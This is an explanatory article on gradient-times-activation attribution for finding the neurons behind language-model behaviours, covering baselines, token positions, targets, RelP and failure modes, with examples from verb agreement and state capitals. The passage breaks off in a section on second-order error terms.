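# Gradient-times-activation scoring: finding the neurons behind a language model's behaviour, and how token positions and targets mislead it

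## How the score is computed and what must be chosen first

Gradient-times-activation scoring estimates how much each neuron in a neural network contributes to a particular output. For a given input, a researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then ranks the neurons from largest product to smallest. Interpretability researchers use the method to find the neurons behind a language model's behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or making a verb agree with its subject.

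Gradient-times-activation scoring is appealing because it takes little compute. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has about 460,000 neurons, and measuring their effects by switching them off one at a time takes at least 460,000 runs of the model. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation estimates all of these effects from one forward and one backward pass. The results are only estimates, and they depend on several choices made before the computation.

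### From tokens to neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give each token's probability of coming next (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Because every token shares the same divisor, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Many studies rely on this when choosing which output to score.

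Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits. Attention in these models only moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt. The logits at that position determine the next token.

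The neurons sit in the MLP blocks. In older designs, a block multiplied its input by a matrix, applied a nonlinear function to each result and multiplied by a second matrix. Most recent models use a gated block instead, from a family that Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted the variant called SwiGLU. The gated block has three matrices, for which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the names gate, up and down projection. The block multiplies its input by the gate projection to get a list of numbers g, and by the up projection to get a second list u of the same length. It passes g through a smooth function, SiLU, which stays near zero for very negative inputs and near the input itself for large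 positive ones. Then it multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

a = SiLU(g) × u

The down projection maps the list of a's back to the width of the residual stream.

Each entry in that list is a neuron, and the value of a at one token position on one prompt is its activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure activations at the same point, after the multiplication and before the down projection. The down projection has one fixed column of numbers for each neuron, and the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream is its activation times that column. The activation can be negative because u can be negative. A negative activation reverses the sign of the column, and an activation near zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

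### Deriving the score

Scoring needs a target, m, which is a single number computed from the model's output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". The target is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradient. It applies the chain rule from the output back toward the input, one layer at a time, and reuses each layer's derivatives to compute those of the layer before. Training uses backpropagation to find how the error depends on the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and we use it to find dm/da, the rate at which the target would change if one activation rose slightly. One backward pass gives that rate for every neuron at every position, including effects that travel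 through later layers.

A rate is not yet an amount. To get an amount, treat m as a function of a single activation and write out its Taylor expansion, which predicts the value at a new point a′ from the value and the slope at the current point a:

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) × dm/da + a remainder that grows with (a′ − a)²

Now ignore the remainder, set a′ to zero and rearrange:

m(a) − m(0) ≈ a × dm/da

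The left side is the amount by which the target falls when someone sets the neuron to zero, and the right side is the gradient-times-activation score. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the same approximation while looking for parts of image classifiers to delete without harm. They dropped the remainder largely because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected it to be small in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In language models, the remainder can be large enough to spoil a ranking of neurons.

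Zero is just one possible point of comparison. With any other baseline a′, the same steps give

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × dm/da

The baseline might be the neuron's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on a second prompt that differs from the first in the property under study. Published formulas differ in the order of subtraction and in which prompt they use for the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, subtract in the opposite order because they estimate the change that a replacement causes, so their signs are reversed. Nanda takes the gradient on the comparison prompt and estimates the effect of inserting the original activation into that run. Both versions would give scores of the same size if the network were linear, but it is nonlinear, so the gradient can differ between the two prompts.

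With the formula above, a positive score means that the neuron's current activation makes the target higher than it would be at the baseline, and a negative score means that it makes the target lower. A neuron with a negative activation and a negative gradient has a positive score, because removing the neuron would raise its activation to zero and so lower the target.

The signs of the scores have the opposite meaning when the researcher differentiates a loss. A loss measures error, typically as minus the log-probability of the right token, so it falls as the behaviour gets stronger. If the researcher replaces m with a loss equal to −m, every gradient and every score changes sign, and the most helpful neurons get the most negative scores. Kramár and colleagues, like many others, avoid this problem by ranking neurons by absolute value, but the resulting list mixes neurons that promote the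 behaviour with neurons that suppress it.

Scoring every neuron takes one forward pass for the activations, one backward pass for the gradients, and one multiplication per neuron. A baseline taken from a second prompt needs one more forward pass. The direct alternative is to change one activation, rerun the model, and repeat. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and each would need its own forward pass. Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 in a coarser case, where it scores the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

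### Four neurons, two rankings

The invented example below shows what the multiplication does for four neurons. The model has received a harmful request, and the target is its score for refusal phrases. The benign activation is each neuron's value on a matched harmless request.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score against zero | Benign activation | Score against benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
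| A | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.56 |

Sorting the neurons by the size of their activation gives C, A, D, B, and sorting by the size of their gradient gives B, D, A, C. Sorting by the score against zero gives a third order, A, B, D, C. Neuron C is the most active but comes last because the target barely responds to it. Neuron B is barely active, but the target responds to it so strongly that it comes a close second. Neuron D's score is positive because its activation and gradient are both negative.

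With the harmless request as the baseline, the order becomes B, D, A, C. Neuron A drops from first place to third. Its activation was 4 on the harmful request and 3.8 on the harmless one, so the difference is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. C has the same activation on both requests, so it scores zero. B and D keep most of their scores because their activations on the harmless request were close to zero.

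Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. With zero as the baseline, the score estimates how much refusal would weaken if the neuron's activation were set to zero. A may well matter for that, perhaps because it supports every kind of answer the model gives. With the benign prompt as the baseline, the score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the difference between the two requests, and A contributes almost nothing. A researcher who wants to know how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones should use the second score. Publishing only the first ranking as a list of "refusal neurons" would be misleading, because A, the top neuron, behaves almost identically when there is nothing to refuse.

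### Ablation, patching and other ways to score a neuron

Several related methods come up wherever researchers use or check gradient-times-activation scores.

The zero-baseline score approximates the result of ablation, a direct measurement in which the researcher sets a neuron to zero, runs the model again and records how the target changes. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average over a dataset, which avoids some of the strange internal states that arise when a neuron takes a value it rarely has in normal use.

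Activation patching replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt and reruns the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe it as a causal intervention because it changes one thing inside the model and observes the result. Attribution patching estimates that result from a gradient, using the baseline formula above, without intervening on the model. Nanda presents it as an exploratory tool for producing hypotheses that slower methods then test. Kramár and colleagues turn that advice into a procedure. They score everything with gradients, then patch the candidates one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, to weed out false positives.

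Integrated gradients accounts for gradients that change between the baseline and the actual activation. Suppose part of a network computes the smaller of a and 1, and a is 2. The gradient there is zero, so gradient times activation gives a score of zero, even though setting a to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients moves the activation in steps from the baseline, here zero, to its actual value, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total distance. The gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the change in output. Each step requires a backward pass.

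Relevance propagation (LRP) still uses a single backward pass but modifies it. RelP, the version Arora and colleagues use, treats several nonlinear pieces of the model as constants at their current values, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. In the gated MLP, it freezes the nonlinear part of SiLU, which leaves a product of a gate term and an up term. If the gate term is 3 and the up term is 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each term by its own gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Both terms depend on the same input, so that input would get twice the credit it should. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, which makes the scores at one layer add up to the same total as the scores at the next.

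### Where the method came from

Mozer and Smolensky used this idea in *Skeletonization* (1988), before it had its current name, to find which units they could remove from a small network. Measuring the error with and without each unit was too slow, so they imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient, where 1 keeps the unit and 0 removes it, and took the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient at 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. They negated it so that useful units, whose removal increases the error, would get positive scores.

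Researchers explaining image classifiers used the same product on the input. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed that multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gave much clearer maps of what a classifier relied on than the gradient alone. They justified this with the Taylor argument for setting the pixel to zero. They also showed that the early form of relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input when the network's nonlinear functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compared each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, an early use of the idea behind today's baselines.

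Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, reported that gradient times activation was already a common measure of a hidden unit's importance, but they considered it a poor one. They proposed conductance instead, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units. It moves the *input* in steps from a baseline to its actual value, and at each step multiplies the gradient for the hidden unit by the change in that unit's activation. The conductances in one layer add up to the total change in the output, but gradient-times-activation scores do not.

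Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the methods on 100 photographs with an image classifier whose units were filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. They ablated high-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the drop in the classifier's output with each method's scores. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. In this test, ranking filters by how strongly they responded was therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of removing them. They warned that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did better in another test, in which they picked a handful of filters with each method and trained new classifiers on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifiers based on conductance were right 69%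 of the time on average over four tasks, against 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the figures were 88% and 84%.

Attribution patching brought the approach to the internals of language models. Nanda developed it while at Anthropic, as a fast substitute for patching every activation separately. Kramár and colleagues credit the formula to Nanda, Molchanov and colleagues, and a 2016 paper by Figurnov and others.

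### Choices that come before any score

The score takes one line of code to compute, but a researcher must first choose a target, the token positions, a baseline, a set of prompts and a way to pool the results into one number per neuron.

The target must be a single number with a usable gradient. Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a changed model's output distribution lies from the original one, doesn't have one at the original model. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so every gradient and every score is zero. More often the target gives usable scores but affects the ranking. Mozer and Smolensky found this with a network that had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the only exception). One hidden unit handled the rule and accounted for fifteen of the sixteen input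 cases, and another handled the exception. When they measured error as the absolute distance from the right answer, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. For the same network, squared error gave scores of 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception unit first. The gradient of squared error shrinks as the error shrinks, and the network had learned the rule cases so well that they contributed little to the scores.

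Language models offer many more targets than that. Common ones, according to Kramár and colleagues, include the loss on the next token, the difference in log-probability between a right and a wrong token, and the probability of the right token. When a behaviour has no single right token, the researcher has to decide which words count. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models label patients as high or low risk for diabetes. They added up the probabilities of several spellings of "HIGH", did the same for "LOW", and used the log-odds between the two totals as the target. They then scored the residual stream, rather than neurons, at each token of the prompt to see which words in the patient's record mattered. Refusal is harder to define as a target because a model can decline in many ways.

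Choosing where to measure the target and choosing where to score neurons are separate decisions. The target usually comes from the logits at the last position of the prompt. Neurons can be scored at any position, because attention carries their effects to later positions and the gradient flows back along the same paths. A 100-token prompt gives each neuron 100 activations and 100 scores, or about 46 million scores in total for Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring only the end of the prompt will miss a neuron that matters only at an earlier word, such as "bomb". Chat prompts complicate the choice of position because they end in formatting tokens that the user didn't type.

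Changing the baseline can completely reorder a list of neurons, as neuron A showed. A baseline of zero needs no second prompt. Arora and colleagues use it for that reason, since researchers often have no natural counterpart for a real-world prompt. But zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, and a large score may then reflect only a constant offset that the neuron has on every input. Using the neuron's mean over a dataset as the baseline removes that offset, while using its value on a matched prompt removes everything the two prompts have in common.

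Because of that last property, the content of the prompts matters as well as their number. Nanda's two sentences about John and Mary differ only in who gives the bag away. Comparing them can reveal how the model keeps track of who should receive it, but not how it works out that the sentence calls for a name, because that computation is the same for both sentences and cancels. A single pair of prompts also introduces accidental effects. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises its logit by about 1 relative to that of "Mary", a third of the logit difference of 3 that Nanda set out to explain. Adding prompts with the names swapped cancels this bias, but other accidental effects may go unnoticed, especially when all the prompts come from a single template.

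The last step is to pool the scores across prompts. A neuron that scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another averages zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompt pairs to keep such neurons visible. Molchanov and colleagues average the signed scores over the positions within one image, take the absolute value, and then average over images, so opposite effects can cancel within an image but not between images. Discarding the sign was especially important for them because they differentiated the training loss, whose average gradient is close to zero almost by definition once training has finished. A signed average would therefore have been of little use. They also found that the typical size of some scores varied with depth in the network, so they rescaled each layer's scores before comparing filters from different layers.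 Without a step like this, a ranking over the whole model can fill up with units from whichever layers produce the largest scores.

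## Verb agreement and state capitals in Llama 3.1

The target and token position are easy to choose for verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", English requires "have" rather than "has", so the target can compare those two words at the position where the model predicts the verb. Arora and colleagues used this task to find how few neurons account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They then studied questions about state capitals, where the target and the baseline are harder to choose.

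### The agreement test

The sentences come from a benchmark by Samuel Marks and others and follow four patterns. The verb may come straight after the subject ("The parents"), after a phrase such as "near the cars", inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers") or after one ("The athlete that the managers like"). Each sentence is paired with one in which the noun that governs the verb switches between singular and plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The target is the logit of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus the logit of the form that fits its partner. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues computed scores on 300 pairs and tested the results on 40 others.

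They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two candidates, so a five-token sentence has more than two million candidates. They averaged each candidate's score over the training pairs and kept the k highest-scoring ones. Interpretability researchers call such a set a circuit.

To test a circuit, they set neurons to their average activation over a dataset and recorded the target, m. They did this with every neuron outside the circuit, then with the circuit's own neurons, and finally with all of them:

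faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m in the normal model − m with everything averaged)

completeness = (m with only the circuit averaged − m with everything averaged) / (m in the normal model − m with everything averaged)

Suppose the target is 4 in the normal model and 0 with everything averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If averaging only the circuit gives 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. Both measures are necessary because a circuit can be enough to produce the behaviour even when other neurons could also produce it. Such a circuit would have high faithfulness, but averaging it would barely lower the target.

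Arora and colleagues first ranked the candidates with integrated gradients, taking ten steps from the partner's activation to the original one. They compared neurons, read before the down projection, with MLP outputs, the 4,096 numbers that each MLP block adds to the residual stream after that projection. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs with similar faithfulness and completeness. Earlier studies had used the outputs as "neurons" in comparisons with other units, which made neurons look worse than they are. Neuron circuits are probably smaller because each neuron has its own nonlinear gate, which makes it more likely to have a distinct function, while the down projection mixes about 14,000 neurons into every output number. Consistent with this explanation, neurons had more extreme scores than outputs, so a few of them could add up to a large effect.

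The main alternatives to neurons are the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of these features. RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten, eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

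### How RelP alters the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with the altered gradient of relevance propagation, which corrects the ordinary gradient in four places.

The first is normalisation. Before each attention part and each MLP block, Llama divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Doubling every number in the stream also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. Multiplying each number by its ordinary gradient and summing the products therefore gives about zero, however much the stream affects the output. Freezing the divisor, which means treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, prevents this cancellation.

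RelP freezes the attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes, so a neuron's score does not include its effect on which positions later attention heads attend to.

In the gated MLP, SiLU(g) equals g × σ(g), where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. RelP freezes σ. At g = 2, SiLU is about 1.76, but its ordinary gradient is 1.09, so multiplying gradient by input gives 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, which is too high. With σ(2) frozen at 0.88, the product is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches SiLU's output.

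Researchers call the halving at each gated product the half rule. For example, when the same upstream activation a supplies both factors, the product is m = a². At a = 2, the gradient is 2a = 4, so gradient times activation gives 8. Setting a to zero lowers m from 4 to 0, so the true effect is 4. The estimate is too large because the slope of a² at 2 is twice its average slope between 0 and 2. Halving the gradient gives the correct effect, 2 × 2 = 4.

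Arora and colleagues prove that this factor of two is general. With σ frozen, doubling the input of a gated block quadruples its output, and for any such function the plain product is exactly twice the output. The error also compounds. Credit that flows back through ten gated blocks would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while credit that bypasses them along the residual stream would not grow. Without the half rule, neurons in early layers would therefore tend to rank too high, because their effects can pass through many blocks.

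The half rule is not always exact. If the baseline is a partner's activation of 1 instead of zero, the true change in a² is 4 − 1 = 3. RelP gives 1 × 2 = 2, the ordinary gradient gives 1 × 4 = 4, and integrated gradients gives 3. The half rule also understates the effect of removing a neuron when two different neurons supply the two factors. If the factors are 3 and 2, removing either neuron loses the whole product of 6, but the half rule gives each a score of 3, so that the scores add up to the right total.

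In practice, RelP can still improve greatly on ordinary attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences much like Nanda's about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so the half rule did not contribute to that gain. The comparison also used one total per MLP block and position, which is much coarser than scoring single neurons.

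RelP doesn't always do better than ordinary attribution patching. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On an error measure where random circuits score 0.74, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08 over five tasks in Llama 3.1.

RelP may not give the best ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of causal interventions, so they train the ranking itself. At each training step, they draw a random circuit size, blend the activations of lower-ranked components with those from the partner prompt, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The first adjustment is a form of gradient times activation difference, and later steps refine it. The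 trained ranking beat all the gradient methods they tested on heads and blocks. They also report the best results on an extended benchmark that includes single neurons and the same four agreement patterns.

### Neurons at the noun and neurons at the verb

Arora and colleagues kept token positions separate and found that different neurons matter at different points in the sentence. They examined a circuit of 500 items for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the high-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers and encoded whether the noun was singular or plural. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, activates strongly on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last token, most of the high-scoring neurons were in the final layers and encoded the form of the coming verb. For example, neuron 10537 in layer 29 is active before forms of "be"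 in English, Italian and Dutch.

A researcher who scored only the last token would find neurons that favour "have" over "has", but would miss many of the neurons that detect more than one secretary. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 ranks first at the noun, with a score of 0.151, but 27th at the last token, with 0.091. The plural-noun neuron in layer 17 ranks second at the noun and is missing from the published list for the last token. Combining the positions into a single ranking doesn't solve the problem, because scores at the last token run as high as 0.516 and push the noun neurons down.

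This also happens in ordinary text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored neurons on 100 web documents, with the logit of the actual next token as the target. More than half the time, the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer was at an earlier token than the one where they measured the target.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Pythia-1b, a smaller open model. They used RelP on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". The largest score was 0.40 at the subject noun and 0.69 at the last token, but below 0.04 at either "the". Starting from the high-scoring neurons and a few found by other means, they assembled a circuit of ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries grammatical number forward, and eight neurons at the last token.

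Yao and colleagues then tested the circuit by replacing its activations with those from the matching sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. This moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to what it would be for that sentence. The shift stayed above 80% when they added an adjective, lengthened the phrase between subject and verb, or put words before the subject. But it fell to 42% when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". They suspect that the neurons at the last token work only when that token ends a noun phrase. If so, a circuit that has passed causal tests can still depend on what kind of word is at a given position.

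### From Dallas to Austin

For their second task, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would begin the answer. Otherwise, the reply might open with "The", and the target would measure the model's choice of that word instead of its choice of capital.

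They used a target from earlier work at Anthropic, the sum of the five highest logits, and didn't pair the questions or name a wrong answer to compare with "Austin". This target works for any prompt, but it measures something different from a logit difference. A neuron that adds 1 to every logit raises the sum by 5, although it leaves every probability unchanged. If "Austin" and "Texas" are both among the top five, a neuron that raises "Austin" by 2 and lowers "Texas" by 2 has no effect on the sum, even though it helps decide the answer. With the "Austin" logit minus the "Texas" logit as the target, the first neuron's effect would be 0 and the second's would be 4.

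Arora and colleagues used zero as the baseline and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the target. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons met this threshold. They picked 23 of these by hand, using another language model's description of each neuron, and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

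The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude using trained features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it is less so because they already knew the earlier groups when they chose which neurons to include, and they left out 234 of the neurons that passed.

They also removed 12 neurons, each in a different layer, from all their circuits. These neurons had appeared on every dataset and at many token positions. They are active on any input, and with a zero baseline the score multiplies the gradient by their full activation, so even a small gradient can lift them over the threshold.

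These neurons may well support most of the model's answers, but they don't help explain how it gets from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues were able to remove them by hand because they had traced enough tasks to notice the same neurons recurring. Someone who studies a single behaviour wouldn't see this repetition and could easily report the neurons as part of the mechanism.

### Changing the answer by steering

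A high score predicts that a neuron affects the model's output. Arora and colleagues tested such predictions by steering, which multiplies the activations of a group of neurons by a factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a factor of 0 ablates the neurons, and a negative factor reverses their effect on the residual stream. For each group in the Dallas circuit, they chose one factor between −4 and 4.

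Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for instance, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. Intervening on the "state" group did not change the top answer, although all six of its neurons had passed the score threshold. The choice of target may partly explain this, since neurons can raise the five highest logits together without affecting which is highest. Other neurons may also carry the same information. The successes call for some caution too, because a factor of −4 is a much stronger intervention than the ablation that the score estimates, and choosing a factor separately for each group makes success more likely.

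The evidence for one neuron is stronger. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and Arora and colleagues steered it on all 50 questions with factors from 0 to 2. Steering this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. So scoring had found one neuron, out of about 460,000, that matters a great deal to this task.

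In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues replaced the manual grouping with an algorithm that sorted the neurons from the capitals questions into 64 clusters. This time they set each cluster's activations to zero, the change that the score is meant to predict. Most clusters had little effect on the top answers, but some had large effects. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without a cluster for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Every neuron in the 64 clusters had passed the score threshold on at least one question, so passing it is weak evidence that a neuron, or even a group of similar neurons, determines the answer.

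### When zero and a partner give the same ranking

A zero baseline had let in the always-active neurons, but it didn't do badly on verb agreement. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test with this baseline, keeping the difference between the two verb forms as the target. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. The result held whether they set the neurons outside the circuit to their average or to zero.

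Yao and colleagues compared the two baselines in Pythia-1b by scoring every neuron once against zero and once against its activation on the partner sentence. The two methods ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024. Blocking the gradient from passing through other MLP blocks affected the rankings more. Yao and colleagues normally did this so that a neuron got credit only for effects that reached the output through attention and the residual stream. When they let the gradient through, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

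The baselines match closely largely because of the task's design. Half of the sentences have a plural subject and half a singular one. The target is always the right verb form minus the wrong one, so it is "are" minus "is" after a plural subject and "is" minus "are" after a singular one. If a neuron's effect on each verb is about the same in both kinds of sentence, its gradient has opposite signs in the two.

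One of the neurons at the subject has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on singular ones. Suppose its gradient is 0.1 in plural sentences and −0.1 in singular ones. It scores 0.33 and 0.01 against zero, an average of 0.17. It scores 3.4 × 0.1 and −3.4 × −0.1 against the partner, an average of 0.34. When the gradients are equal and opposite like these, the first average is half the second for every neuron, so the ranking doesn't change. A neuron whose activation is always 4 would score 0.4 and −0.4 against zero, so its average would be zero, as it is against the partner. The balanced data therefore remove the always-active neurons that Arora and colleagues had to delete by hand in the capitals task, where the target never changes sign.

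The choice of baseline matters even less in Pythia's circuit, because all ten neurons at the subject have activations near zero on singular nouns. For a plural sentence, a baseline of zero is therefore almost the same as the activation on its singular partner.

Refusal may lack both properties. A study of refusal typically uses the same target on every prompt, such as the score for refusal phrases, and may compute the scores on harmful requests alone, so nothing cancels a constant activation. Neurons that matter for refusal may also be active on harmless requests, like neuron A in the invented example, and could then rank much lower when scored against a harmless prompt than against zero. RelP doesn't remove this difference, because it changes only the gradient. A study that applies it to refusal still has to compute both rankings to check whether they agree.

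## Where the score and the measured effect of a neuron disagree

The baseline determines which change the score should predict, but the prediction can still be wrong. In the earlier example, m = min(a, 1), the target m stops increasing once the unit's activation a passes 1. The unit's score is then 0, even though setting a to zero would lower m from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients does detect this effect. Researchers call such a unit saturated and call a missed effect a false negative.

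The formula can also overestimate the effect of the same unit. Suppose the unit's activation starts at 0.5, where the gradient is 1, and a researcher replaces it with a value of 3 from another prompt. The formula predicts a rise of 2.5, but m cannot exceed 1, so the actual rise is 0.5.

Syed and colleagues found overestimates like this in 2023, when they compared gradient estimates with activation patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The estimated and measured effects correlated weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that the gradient overestimates effects by about a factor of two. When they moved the activation of a badly overestimated edge gradually toward its replacement, the target changed quickly at first and then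 levelled off.

Halving every score would not make the estimates accurate, because the twofold figure mostly reflects scatter. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. A slope of about one half therefore means that the estimates and the measured effects varied by about the same amount. The model had only attention layers, so there were no neurons to test.

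Inaccurate estimates can still rank components well. In two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered previously traced circuits better than ACDC, a much slower search based on activation patching.

### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two main causes, one of which is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and softmax turns the results into weights. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

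For example, a comparison value of 7 relative to the other positions gives a weight of 0.999, and the slope of the curve there is about 0.0009. If a replacement key lowers the value to −1, the weight falls by 0.73, to 0.27. The gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0009, or about 0.007, which is a hundred times too small.

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturated attention by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the output. This adds less compute than two forward passes. The correction changes the scores of queries and keys but not those of neurons, so a neuron that works by changing where a saturated head attends can still score close to zero.

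The other cause is cancellation. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. These effects can have opposite signs, so a modest error in estimating one can hide the total effect. For example, if the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.

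The remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0 and the other nine passes give 0. The result is 1.0 / 9 ≈ 0.11, which is still too low but no longer zero.

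GradDrop did help with neurons. When Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, it greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. For two of the neurons they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. A third had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case too, it must have happened between different indirect routes.

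Such neurons were a small minority. Cancellation also tends to depend on the particular prompts, so GradDrop was less useful when scores were averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain gradient score for scoring neurons over a set of prompts. They also advise reading neurons after the nonlinearity, because the target responds more linearly to the activation there and the effect of an intervention is the same. They tested how well the scores ordered the neurons, but did not test how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the measured ones.

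### Adding curvature to the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the size of the error directly. If δ is the change in a single activation, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

error = ½ × δ² × (second derivative of m) + a remainder

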